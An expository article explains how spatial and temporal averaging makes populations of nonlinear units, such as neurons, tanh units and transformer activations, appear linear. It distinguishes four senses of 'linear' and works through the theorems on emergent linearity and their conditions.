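# How averaging makes nonlinear neural units look linear, and what this means for linear models of neural networks

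## Units, averages and four meanings of "linear"

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, consists of many small elements that pass signals to one another. Each element, or unit, uses a rule to turn its input into an output. For both the neurons in a brain and the artificial neurons in a language model, this rule is nonlinear, so doubling the input does not double the output. Much of what networks can do depends on this nonlinearity, because a single linear layer can compute anything that a stack of linear layers can.

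Linear models nevertheless describe some large networks well. In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) fitted linear and nonlinear models to recordings of resting human brains, and none of the nonlinear models forecast the signals better than the best linear one. Each signal pools the activity of a great many neurons, which is a large part of their explanation for the result.

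Researchers also use linear models to study artificial networks. They estimate a property such as the sentiment of a text from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, or they approximate some of the model's layers with a matrix. These measurements also combine many units, so the explanation from brains may apply to them too. The question is whether it does, and more generally what we can conclude about a network from a good linear fit to the combined output of many nonlinear units. The word "linear" makes this question harder to answer because people use it for at least four claims that can be true or false separately.

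### Nonlinear units and their averages

The standard textbook unit applies tanh (the hyperbolic tangent), an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Small inputs come out almost unchanged (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997), but the output saturates as inputs grow. An input of 1 gives 0.76, and an input of 2 gives only 0.96.

A spatial average is the mean activity of many units at one moment. A temporal average is the mean of one signal over time. A low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones, has a similar effect. A functional MRI signal involves both kinds of averaging, because it pools the neurons of a region and tracks their activity only through the slow response of the blood supply. A macroscopic variable is a quantity computed from many units, such as an average. A readout is any quantity that an outside observer, or a later part of the network, computes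 from the network's internal activity.

How much an average differs from its members depends on whether they move together. If a thousand units move in lockstep, their mean is the same as any one of them. *On the Emergence of Linear Behavior in Large-Scale Dynamical Systems* (Ahmed, Ahmed and Nozari, 2025) excludes this case from its theorem on averages with a condition called mixing, which requires the statistical dependence between units to fade to zero as the distance between them grows.

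### Linear models, slopes and interactions

A linear model of one signal forecasts the next value by multiplying the present value by a number and sometimes adding a constant. With several signals, a matrix replaces the number, so each forecast is a weighted sum of all the present values. Nozari and colleagues' definition allows the weights to change over time but not to depend on the state of the system. A tanh unit breaks this rule because the ratio of its output to its input depends on the input, falling from 0.76 at an input of 1 to 0.48 at an input of 2.

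The usual score for a forecast is R², the share of a signal's variance that the model predicts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared forecast errors to the sum of the signal's squared deviations from its mean. Suppose a signal takes the values 2, 4 and 6, and a model forecasts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. For a slowly changing signal, a forecast of no change, known as the zero model, scores close to 1, so a high R² means little unless it beats the zero model's score.

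Slopes, by contrast, describe the effect of a small change in the input. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2, so a small change passes through the unit in full at 0, shrinks to less than half at 1 and almost disappears at 2. For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of slopes at one point, with one entry for each pair of input and output. A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, while the Jacobian of other smooth functions varies from point to point. For these, multiplying the Jacobian by the input generally does not give the output. At an input of 1, for example, the slope of tanh times the input is 0.42, but the output is 0.76. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a language model's ordinary Jacobian at a given text likewise does not exactly reproduce the output, even for that text.

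An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two features each add 1 to the input of a tanh unit when present. Either one alone raises the output from 0 to 0.76, so their separate effects sum to 1.52. Both together raise it to only 0.96, so the interaction is −0.56.

### Transformers, probes and surrogates

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it carries a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes two more vectors and adds them to the stream. Attention produces the first by bringing in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network called the MLP produces the second.

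*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why adding layers' outputs together does not make a transformer linear. A late vector in the stream is the sum of everything that the earlier layers added. But if a researcher adds some vector v halfway up, the final vector does not simply shift by v, because every later layer now receives a different input and adds something different. For example, if the stream is a single number h and a layer adds tanh(h) to it, then 1 becomes 1.76, but 2 becomes 2.96 instead of the 3.52 that linearity would require. A network without residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest, so if the sum made transformers linear, it would make every network linear.

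A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict one property from a network's activations, without changing the network. The researcher records the activations for many labelled texts, fits one weight per coordinate, and tests the weighted sum on texts not used in the fitting.

A linear surrogate is harder to get right, because it replaces part of the network and must reproduce what that part does. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, built surrogates for the GPT-2 family of language models. They treat the layers as steps in time and the last token's vector as the state of the system. For a given prompt, they estimate the Jacobian of each layer and compress it to 32 dimensions. The product of these matrices predicts how a small push at one layer changes a score at the end. *Local Linearity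 of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also approximates transformer layers with matrices, to compute pushes that steer the model.

### Four claims under one name

The four claims are these:

(a) The best forecast of a macroscopic variable from its present value is linear.

(b) Small perturbations have proportional effects, so that half the push brings half the response.

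(c) A weighted sum of the activations recovers a property.

(d) The effects of several features add up, without interactions.

Claim (a) is about a conditional mean: the mean of the values that follow all the moments at which an average has a certain value. The claim holds if these means lie on a straight line when plotted against the starting value. Ahmed and colleagues prove a statement of this form in the limit of infinitely many units, where the forecast may also use the average of the noise that reaches the units.

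Such a forecast can be linear even when every unit is nonlinear. Suppose each of a thousand units carries a number and has a gate. At each step the unit keeps its number if the gate is open and drops to zero if it is shut, and each gate opens at random half of the time, regardless of the numbers. The best forecast for the next average is always half the current one, for example 0.2 if the average is now 0.4, so (a) holds exactly. But inside each unit the number and the gate multiply. Neither a number behind a shut gate nor an open gate with nothing behind it has any effect, so the whole response comes from the combination and (d) fails completely.

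Claim (b) is weak because every smooth function satisfies it at every point, since a smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification. The tanh unit with two features satisfies (b) everywhere and still violates (d) by the 0.56 computed above. A unit that satisfies (b) need not satisfy (a) either. If a thousand identical tanh units run in lockstep, each feeding its output back to itself as its next input, their average follows the tanh curve exactly, and no straight line forecasts it as well. Nozari and colleagues stress a similar difference between replacing a curve by its expected slope, which is an approximation, and averaging over many units, which can produce a truly linear relation. Local linearity alone is therefore not a discovery about a surrogate built from Jacobians. The important questions are how large a perturbation the approximation tolerates and how much the Jacobian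 varies from one input to another.

Claim (c) concerns what someone can read from the activity, which may have little to do with how the network produced it. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a code with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour. One neuron with a weight of 1 is enough to read off "red circle", and the sum of all the red neurons gives "red". But the red-circle neuron responds only to red and circle together, not to a red square or a blue circle, so (d) fails at that neuron even though (c) holds for every property in the example. Claim (c) doesn't require (b) either. A unit that outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it indicates perfectly whether its input exceeded the threshold, but a tiny push near the threshold may do nothing or flip the output entirely. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear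 Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that even random, untrained networks satisfy (c) for many properties once they have enough units.

Additive effects do not guarantee that a weighted sum can recover the features. Take a single neuron whose activity is z₁ + 2z₂, where the features z₁ and z₂ are each either 0 or 1. There is no interaction, so (d) holds. The possible activities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and z₁ is present at 1 and 3 but absent at 0 and 2. No weight and cutoff can separate these two groups, but checking whether the activity is odd recovers z₁ every time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a suitable additive encoding that uses a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k). For a linear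 readout, the number has to grow roughly with the square of k.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the interest in linear probes goes back to the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put in its popular form. The hypothesis holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives queen. This does not make the network linear. Elhage and colleagues say that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

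That wording conflated two ideas, as Chris Olah, one of its authors, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One idea is that a feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the vectors of features that occur together add up, and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah thinks the mathematical property is much deeper. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a linear direction, in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Olah's definition allows features with several dimensions, provided that they still add and scale, so a circular representation need not be a counterexample to it.

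The hypothesis mainly concerns (c), the claim that probes test, and does not cover (a) or (b). Its additive formula is also a narrow case of (d), because the effect that adds up is the activation vector at one place in the network. Later layers may respond to that vector with interactions of any size. Garg and colleagues separate the two parts of the hypothesis, calling the additive formula linear representation and the weighted-sum readout linear accessibility. The odd-or-even neuron above has linear representation but not linear accessibility.

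Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can test it without specifying a model, a location in that model, a feature and a set of data. Their best example is a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 per cent accuracy. Only the definition of the feature had changed. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a linear representation from its use. A probe can show that a weighted sum recovers a feature, but to learn whether the later layers rely on that feature, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

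## How averaging turns a curved relation into a straight one

Each of N tanh units receives its own input x_i, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and returns y_i = tanh(x_i). An observer sees only the mean input x̄ and the mean output ȳ, and wants to predict ȳ from x̄. If y_i is the unit's activity one step later, this is the single-step case of claim (a).

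### The mean of many tanh units

The best prediction for one unit is the tanh curve itself, but for many units the observer has to work out what the separate inputs may be when their mean is m.

Write each input as the mean plus a deviation, x_i = x̄ + d_i. The variance of x̄ is 1/N. The covariance of x_i with x̄ is also 1/N, because x_i makes up one Nth of the mean and the other inputs have nothing to do with it. That leaves d_i with zero covariance with x̄, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. The variance of d_i is what remains, 1 − 1/N. So an observer who knows that the mean is m still knows very little about any one input: it follows a normal distribution around m with variance 1 − 1/N. The best prediction of the mean output is therefore

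E[ȳ | x̄ = m] = E[tanh(m + √(1 − 1/N) · Z)],

where E stands for the expected value and Z is a standard normal variable. For N = 1 the Z term disappears and the formula gives tanh(m) again. For N = 100 it averages the tanh curve over a bell-shaped window around m, with a standard deviation of almost 1.

This smoothing makes the curve straighter. The tangent to tanh at 0 has slope 1, and at an input of 1, tanh is 24 per cent below this tangent. For large N, the smoothed curve has slope 0.61 at 0 and reaches 0.55 at m = 1, which is 9 per cent below its own tangent.

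A 9 per cent bend would be visible in a plot, but the mean of many independent inputs rarely reaches 1. Its standard deviation is 1/√N, so with 100 units it stays between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95 per cent of the time. At m = 0.2, the formula gives 0.1210 and the best straight line gives 0.1211.

The narrow range would not be enough without the smoothing. For example, a threshold unit outputs 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so its graph has a jump at 0 that remains at any magnification. Averaging over the spread of the inputs first turns this jump into a gentle slope, and the small movements of the mean then cover only a short, nearly straight piece of it.

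### What the average loses

The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For a single tanh unit with standard normal input, the slope is 0.606. The variance of the output is 0.394, so the line has an R² of 0.606²/0.394, or 0.93. Averaging over N independent units divides the covariance and both variances by N. These factors cancel, so the line for the average has the same slope and R² as the line for one unit.

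Before averaging, the nonlinear model fits perfectly, because tanh(x_i) can be computed exactly from x_i. The formula above shows how fast averaging removes this advantage. The table gives the R² of the best possible curve for tanh units, threshold units, and units that square their input.

| Units averaged | tanh (best line: 0.930) | threshold (best line: 0.637) | square (best line: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
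| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.641 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.638 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.930 | 0.637 | 0.010 |

The two models end up equally accurate because the nonlinear one gets worse. With independent inputs, averaging destroys the information that made the nonlinear model better and does not make the linear model more accurate.

An example with two tanh units shows how averaging loses information. Suppose their mean input is 1. If both inputs are 1, the mean output is 0.76. If they are 2 and 0, it is 0.48, and if they are 3 and −1, it is 0.12. The two inputs together determine the mean output, but no function of the mean input alone, straight or curved, can give the right answer in all three cases.

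The column for squaring units shows that a linear model can be as good as any nonlinear model and still predict nothing. Inputs of 3 and −3 both give 9, so the best line is flat. With 100 units, even the best curve explains only 1 per cent of the variance, so the flat line is practically optimal for the average, although each unit's output is exactly the square of its input.

### The slope and stochastic linearization

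For normal inputs, the slope of 0.61 equals the mean slope of the tanh curve over the units' inputs. Engineers have long used this mean slope in stochastic linearization, also called quasilinearization, which replaces a curve y = f(x) with the expected slope times x to make a nonlinear system easier to analyse.

For a single unit with an input of 2, the line predicts 1.21, but the unit outputs 0.96. Anyone with records of that unit's inputs and outputs could fit a better curve. For the mean of 100 units, no prediction based on x̄ has a higher R² than the same line, to three decimal places.

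Even the expected slope of a unit's curve matches the slope of the line relating the averages only under special conditions. If the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2 instead of following a bell curve, the expected slope of tanh is 0.48, but the averages follow a line with slope 0.61. Ahmed and Nozari proved in *On the Linearizing Effect of Spatial Averaging in Large-Scale Populations* that the right slope in general is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Their result for static units requires independent inputs from one common distribution, and finite means and variances of inputs and outputs. The function from input to output can otherwise have any shape. One of their simulations uses a cubic curve cut into a staircase, and the relation between the averages still becomes straight with modest numbers of units. Ahmed and colleagues later extended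 the theory to units that differ and interact.

The slope depends on the inputs as well as the units. If the standard deviation of the normal inputs doubles from 1 to 2, more units sit on the flat parts of the curve, and the slope for the average drops from 0.61 to 0.36, even though every unit still applies tanh. An experimenter who fits the line under one set of conditions therefore needs to check how widely the inputs spread under another before using it there.

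### Pushing all the units together

So far the mean input has moved only because independent inputs happened not to cancel exactly. Suppose instead that a stimulus adds 2 to every input at once. The mean input moves to about 2, where the line predicts a mean output of 1.21, but a tanh unit never outputs more than 1. The true mean output is E[tanh(2 + Z)], about 0.865.

The mean output is also nonlinear for smaller added inputs. Adding 1 to every unit's input raises the mean output to 0.55, so if effects were proportional, adding 2 would raise it to 1.10. When two features each add 1 to every unit's input, the mean output is 0.865. The interaction between them is therefore 0.865 − 1.10, or about −0.24. This is smaller in magnitude than the −0.56 for the single unit with no other input, so averaging has reduced the saturation but not removed it.

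Recordings of the undisturbed population would show almost no sign of this, because a mean input of 2 lies 20 standard deviations from the centre for 100 units and 200 standard deviations for 10,000 units. A linear model can therefore be the best model of all recordings made at rest and still fail when the population receives a strong stimulus.

This is consistent with Ahmed and Nozari's theorem. They subtract the expected value from each input and divide the sum by √N instead of N, so that the fluctuations stay the same size as the population grows. A fixed value on their scale therefore corresponds to an ever smaller deviation of the ordinary mean. Shifting every unit by 2 corresponds to a shift of 2√N on that scale, which grows without limit.

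Some equations for whole populations explicitly keep the nonlinearity for shared input. *Macroscopic equations governing noisy spiking neuronal populations* (2013) replaces the neurons' averaged nonlinear behaviour with a term that is linear in the population's mean activity and a nonlinear function of the input the population receives from outside and through its connections. This split is an assumption based on a simpler neuron model, and calculating the nonlinear function requires inputs and synapses that change slowly compared with the neurons. Still, the form matches the tanh example in that a population can respond nonlinearly to input its members share.

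### Simulations of spatial averaging

Nozari and colleagues simulated the tanh example before the theory existed. They generated pairs of signals, a random x_i(t) and its tanh, over 2,000 time points, and averaged across pairs. They then compared two predictors of the mean output on data they had not used for fitting. One was ordinary linear regression, and the other estimated the mean of ȳ from data points with similar x̄, without assuming any particular curve. Given enough data, no predictor that uses only x̄ can do better than the second. With about five or more pairs, the relation looked linear. The exact calculation is consistent with this, since at five units the best curve outperforms the best line by only 0.002.

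The figure of five depends on the inputs being independent, but neurons in the same region usually share some of their input. To test the effect of shared input, Nozari and colleagues placed the pairs at random points in a sphere and made the inputs correlated, more strongly for close neighbours than for distant ones. The advantage of the nonlinear predictor shrank in every version as they averaged over more pairs, and it vanished whenever the correlation faded with distance, even slowly.

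When the correlation between inputs does not fade with distance, part of their variation remains after averaging. Suppose any two inputs have a correlation of 0.25, however far apart the units are. The mean input then keeps a standard deviation of at least 0.5 no matter how many units contribute to it, so it still covers the bent part of the smoothed curve. As the number of units grows without limit, their private fluctuations cancel, the best curve predicts the mean output perfectly, and the best line reaches an R² of 0.996. Averaging improves the linear model here, unlike in the independent case, but it leaves a small nonlinearity that adding more units cannot remove. Few people would look for a nonlinearity after seeing an R² of 0.996, yet this population saturates under a strong common input just as the independent one does.

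A tanh unit is also a mild case, because a line already captures 93 per cent of the variance in its output. The group therefore repeated the test with the Izhikevich model, a standard model of a spiking neuron with two variables, the voltage across the cell membrane and a slower recovery variable. The voltage's rate of change depends on the square of the voltage, and when the voltage reaches 30 millivolts it jumps back to −65. With the settings in the simulation, the neuron fires repeatedly, and its two variables trace the same closed loop each time, a robust loop that no linear system can produce.

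Nozari and colleagues started identical neurons at random points on the loop, averaged both variables over the population, and tested how well the averages predicted the mean rate of change of the voltage. It took somewhere between 100 and 10,000 neurons for the nonlinearity to disappear. As in the table above, the linear model's accuracy stayed roughly constant while the nonlinear model's accuracy dropped to the same level.

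### Averaging over time

The derivation for the tanh units also applies to a single unit that receives a new independent input at every moment, because it does not require the inputs to belong to different units. When the unit's input and output are averaged over windows of 100 moments, the mean input varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.1, and knowing it leaves each separate input almost as uncertain as before. The relation between a window's mean input and mean output is straight for the same reasons, with the same slope and the same R² of 0.93.

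Successive values of a real signal tend to resemble each other, though, and this has the same effect as correlation between units has when averaging over space. If the input barely changes within a window, all the outputs in the window are nearly equal. The mean output is then close to the tanh of the mean input, and the relation keeps its full curve. Most signals fall between this case and that of independent values. If each input has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on, the mean of 100 inputs varies about as much as the mean of six independent ones. The window therefore has to be much longer to straighten the relation as much as it would with independent inputs.

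A low-pass filter does this averaging continuously, since its output at each moment is a weighted average of the signal around that moment. Lowering the cut-off frequency, above which the filter weakens oscillations, lengthens the averaging window. A signal whose neighbouring values are similar has a narrow bandwidth, meaning that most of its power is at low frequencies.

Nozari and colleagues passed a random signal and its tanh through the same low-pass filter and found that lowering the cut-off removed the nonlinear predictor's advantage over the linear one. They repeated this with signals whose power fell off more or less steeply towards high frequencies. The advantage eventually vanished for all of them, but signals with a narrower bandwidth needed a lower cut-off, because a filter can only average over variation that the signal contains.

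Filtering can also straighten a curved relation without any randomness. If the input to a tanh unit is the wave 2·sin(ωt), the output is a wave with flattened peaks. This output is the sum of a sine wave at the original frequency with amplitude 1.12, another at three times that frequency with amplitude 0.19, and weaker ones at five times, seven times and so on. A sharp low-pass filter with its cut-off between the first two frequencies leaves the input unchanged and removes all but the first wave from the output. The filtered output is then exactly proportional to the input, with a factor of 0.56.

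In this case the linear model becomes more accurate, with its R² rising from 0.97 to 1, because the filter removes the part of the output that the line could not predict. Nozari and colleagues found a similar result when they filtered the signals of a single simulated Izhikevich neuron. That simulation had no noise, and the nonlinear model stayed almost perfect throughout while the linear model's accuracy rose to match it. So the rule that averaging does not change the linear model's accuracy holds for independent variation but not for every signal.

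The curve still determines the slope of the line. The filtered output is 0.56 times the input when the input wave has an amplitude of 2, and 0.94 times the input when the amplitude is 0.5. The relation is exactly straight at each amplitude, but a line fitted at one is badly wrong at the other.

Brain recordings involve this kind of filtering whether or not the experimenter wants it. Functional MRI measures a slow blood response. Electrodes inside the skull respond much faster, but mostly to currents that synapses and cell membranes have already smoothed. These electrodes also pool large numbers of neurons, so their signal, like that of functional MRI, is averaged both over time and across neurons.

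### Noise and small samples

Averaging changes the signal itself, so even with a perfect instrument and unlimited data, the relation between x̄ and ȳ in a large population of independent units would still be straight. Nozari and colleagues also simulated two conditions that leave the curve in the signal but prevent an observer from detecting it.

Measurement noise can also average a curved relation. An instrument that measures the input to a single tanh unit might add random noise with the same variance as the input. If the instrument reads s, the true input follows a normal distribution around s/2 with variance 1/2, and the best prediction of the output is E[tanh(s/2 + √(1/2) · Z)]. This is the curve for the average of two units, with s/2 in place of m. The noise smooths the tanh for the observer much as the spread of the inputs did in a population.

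Noise lowers the linear model's accuracy, while averaging over independent units does not. With this noise on the input, the best line has an R² of 0.465 and the best curve 0.473. If the recording of the output is equally noisy, both scores halve, to 0.233 and 0.236, and the linear model has lost three quarters of its accuracy. The remaining difference of 0.003 is very hard to detect. In the simulations, noise as strong as the signal completely hid the nonlinearity without any averaging.

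A better instrument, or repeated measurements of the same events, would reveal a tanh curve hidden by noise, but measuring x̄ and ȳ more precisely would not recover a curve removed by averaging. The only way to see the units' curve in that case is to record from smaller groups of units or to drive them together. Nozari and colleagues point out that a linear filter meant to clean noisy data is more likely to straighten the relation further, since it averages over time. They estimate that the signal in resting functional MRI is roughly 2 to 14 times as strong as the scanner noise. Noise at that level would not by itself hide a curve like tanh, but they think it may hide any bend that remains after averaging.

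The other condition is a shortage of data. This simulation used no noise or averaging, and the output was the tanh of a sum of n inputs. The nonlinear predictor had about 1,000 data points to learn from. It fitted a separate linear model around each point, giving more weight to nearby data. This easily beat a single linear model fitted to all the data when there were few inputs, but not when there were about 40 or more, even though the inputs fully determined the output.

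In many dimensions, almost no data points are near each other. A grid with two values for each of n inputs has 2ⁿ points, or about a trillion for 40 inputs. To find any neighbours, the predictor had to widen its neighbourhoods until each covered most of the data, which made it a global linear model too. A tie between the two models then reflects the number of data points more than the properties of the system.

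Prior knowledge can get around this. Someone who suspects that only the sum of the inputs matters can plot the output against that sum, and 1,000 points will show the tanh curve clearly. But a nonlinear model with the wrong form can fit worse than a straight line, and Nozari and colleagues suggest this is one reason most of their nonlinear models performed worse than linear ones on real recordings.

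## The theorem on spatial averaging and the cases it excludes

The tanh units had independent inputs and no connections. Units in a real network differ from one another and affect each other, so their average might not become linear. In *A General Theory of Emergent Linearity in Complex Dynamical Systems* (2025), Ahmed, Ahmed and Nozari proved that it does become linear if the connections are short and the dependence between units fades fast enough with distance.

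### The statement

Number the units in a row. Unit i updates its state by its own rule,

x_i(t+1) = f_i(x_{i−τ}(t), …, x_{i+τ}(t), w_i(t)),

where w_i(t) is random noise and τ is a fixed number. In one step, a unit therefore responds only to neighbours at most τ places away. The rules may have any shape and may differ from unit to unit, provided that a single bound limits the size of all their outputs. The average of N units is

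x̄(t) = Σ (x_i(t) − E[x_i(t)]) / √(N·h(N)).

As in the earlier theorem for static units, x̄ measures only deviations from the expected course, on a scale that keeps them from shrinking as N grows. The factor h(N) is new and corrects for dependence. It is constant for independent units and usually grows with N if the units are positively correlated, because their sum then varies more. The averaged noise w̄(t) has the same scaling. As N goes to infinity,

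E[x̄(t+1) | x̄(t) = ξ, w̄(t) = ω] → A(t)·ξ + B(t)·ω.

If each state is a single number, A(t) is the covariance of x̄(t+1) and x̄(t) divided by the variance of x̄(t), and B(t) is the same ratio with w̄(t) in place of x̄(t). If each state has several components, A(t) and B(t) are matrices. This is claim (a), with the averaged noise as a second input.

Ahmed and Nozari proved this in 2022 for identical units with independent noise and no connections. In that case A(t) is the slope of the best-fitting line for a single unit. One of their simulations used the rule x(t+1) = 10x(t)/(1 + x(t)²) plus noise, under which each unit stays near 3 or −3 for long stretches and occasionally jumps between them. The average of many such units becomes linear, and a simplified version shows why. If each unit has a 1 per cent chance of jumping at each step, an excess of units on the positive side shrinks at each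 step to an average of 98 per cent of its size, whatever that size is.

The 2025 theorem also covers units that differ from one another, local connections, and dependence that fades with distance, and it gives a rate of convergence. Both papers give further conditions, such as noise whose distribution never changes, under which A(t) and B(t) settle to constants.

### The proof

Each unit has a triple made up of its next state, its present state and its noise. The theorem assumes that the present states and noises of distant units are nearly independent, so the triples of distant units are nearly independent too. A next state depends only on units within τ places, so triples n places apart are no more dependent than present states and noises n − 2τ places apart.

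The central limit theorem then applies to the triples. In its best-known form, the sum of many independent random quantities, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Ahmed and colleagues took a version for single numbers that allows fading dependence and extended it to vectors. As a result, x̄(t+1), x̄(t) and w̄(t) become jointly normal. Separate normality would not be enough. If X is standard normal, and Y equals X when X lies between −1 and 1 and equals −X otherwise, then Y is also standard normal, but the graph of Y against X is broken into three pieces.

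For jointly normal variables, the conditional mean is always linear. As with the normal inputs of the tanh units, x̄(t+1) splits into a multiple of x̄(t) and an independent remainder with mean zero, so only the multiple affects the forecast. The noise contributes a separate term because it is independent of the present states. The nonlinear rules f_i still determine the covariances, and through them A(t) and B(t).

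In the last step, convergence to a joint normal distribution fixes the mean of x̄(t+1) when x̄(t) lies in a small interval, but not necessarily when x̄(t) has one exact value. Suppose each unit independently holds 0, 1 or √2. Two combinations of these values have the same sum only if the counts of each value are the same. An observer who knew the exact sum could therefore work out how many units hold each value, and from that the exact average of any function of those values. Limited precision makes this impossible in large populations, so the exception has no practical importance, but the theorem is best read as a result about averages that an observer knows approximately.

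### How fast dependence has to fade

Some of the conditions are mild. The noise must have zero mean and finite variance, and it must not affect a unit's state until the next step. A technical condition prevents any stretch of the row from varying far out of proportion to an equally long stretch at the start. The authors also consider the bound on the f_i harmless, because real physical quantities are bounded.

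Mixing is the demanding condition. It concerns the correlation between any quantity computed from the units up to and including j and any quantity computed from the units from j + n onward. The row is mixing if the largest such correlation, over all pairs of quantities and all j, falls to zero as n grows.

This condition is stricter than requiring the ordinary correlation between two units to fade. A normal variable x with mean zero is uncorrelated with x², although x determines x². The f_i can turn this kind of dependence into ordinary correlation one step later, so the condition has to exclude it. The condition also applies to the noise, so a random input shared by all units violates it, however weak the input is.

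The dependence must also fade fast enough for h(N) to vary slowly, meaning that doubling N hardly changes h(N) when N is large. If every unit has variance σ² and units n places apart have correlation ϱ(n), the variance of their sum is

Nσ² + 2σ² · Σ (N − n)·ϱ(n), with n running from 1 to N − 1.

For ϱ(n) = 1/n, the variance per unit grows like log N. Going from one million units to two million raises h by only 5 per cent, and the proof works. For ϱ(n) = 1/√n, the variance per unit grows like √N, so doubling the population raises h by 41 per cent at any size, and the proof fails. Ahmed and colleagues therefore put the boundary roughly at correlations that decay as 1/n. Mixing alone does not guarantee that correlations decay fast enough, since correlations of 1/log(1 + n) also fade to zero, but far too slowly.

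If correlations decay more slowly than the theorem requires, the theorem doesn't apply, but the network's average may still be linear. In the simulations by Nozari and colleagues described earlier, the nonlinear predictor lost its advantage even when correlations decayed slowly.

A second version of the theorem replaces places in the row with positions in physical space, and averages over all units within a growing radius. The units may be scattered at random, as long as their number grows in proportion to the volume. Correlations must decay much faster in this version. In three dimensions, the number of units at distance r from a given unit grows like r², so correlations that decay as 1/r have a sum that grows with the square of the radius. The sum grows logarithmically, as before, only if correlations decay as 1/r³.

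Ahmed and colleagues think the spatial version of the theorem rigorously explains the linearity of brain recordings, and they cite studies in which correlations between neurons fall with distance. But falling pairwise correlations don't establish that the activity is mixing, or that it mixes fast enough for the theorem to apply.

### How many units it takes

For independent units with bounded states, Ahmed and colleagues prove that the difference between the true conditional mean and the linear one is at most a constant times 1/√N. The squaring units in the earlier table show this rate. Their best curve explains 1/N of the variance and their best line explains none, so the remaining nonlinearity is 1/√N times the size of the average's fluctuations. For the tanh units, the nonlinearity shrinks faster, like 1/N, because tanh is symmetric about zero.

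The proved bound applies to averages within a small interval, and its denominator contains the square of the probability that the average falls there. This is not a problem around the expected value, but for an interval at a fixed distance from it, the probability shrinks exponentially as N grows and the bound becomes useless. The difference itself need not shrink there either. At a mean input of 1, the curve for the tanh units stays 9 per cent below its tangent however many units there are, and clipping the inputs at ±5 to make them bounded would hardly change this. So the rate applies only to values that the average often takes.

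Dependence between units weakens the guarantee. If correlations fade as n^(−3/2), for example, the available bound shrinks only like N^(−1/6)·log N. For a million units, N^(−1/6)·log N is about 1.4, while 1/√N is 0.001. The simulations suggest that actual networks may converge much faster, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### New conditions and the subtracted mean

A(t) and B(t) depend on the probability distribution of the states and the noise, but not on the values that occur in a particular run. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise this because it makes the limit linear. They illustrate it with the system y(t+1) = E[y(t)]·y(t), which starts from a normal distribution with mean e (about 2.72). The multiplier can be calculated in advance and is the same in every run (2.72, then 7.39, then 54.6), so it is not a nonlinearity, though it may look like one.

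The multipliers depend on the starting distribution. Every multiplier is 1 if the starting mean is 1, but they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625 if it is 0.5. Each case is linear by the paper's definition, yet a model fitted to one of them fails on the others. New inputs can also change the matrices in a linear model of a network, even if the network itself stays the same, just as a wider spread of inputs changed the slope for the tanh units.

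The mean in the same example also changes nonlinearly, because the expected value is squared at each step, so that m(t+1) = m(t)². The theorem does not describe this change, because x̄ contains only deviations from the expected value. Likewise, if uncoupled tanh units all start close to 2 and feed their outputs back as inputs, their expected mean goes from 2 to 0.96 to 0.75, following the tanh curve. Only the small deviations from these values follow a linear rule, which multiplies them by 0.07 in the first step and by 0.44 in the second.

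A stimulus that reaches the whole population changes the expected value and usually the matrices too. This is why the tanh population could look linear at rest and still saturate when driven.

### Synchrony and clusters

The standard model for synchrony comes from the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko, and Tanzi (2022), in *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators*, reviews what researchers have learned from it. Each unit applies the function f(x) = 1 − ax² and then moves a fraction ε of the way towards the average of all the results:

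x_i(t+1) = (1 − ε)·f(x_i(t)) + (ε/N) · Σ f(x_j(t)).

For many values of a, a single unit is chaotic, meaning it moves irregularly and tiny differences between starting points grow quickly. If the coupling is strong enough to synchronise the units, their average follows 1 − ax² exactly, however many there are.

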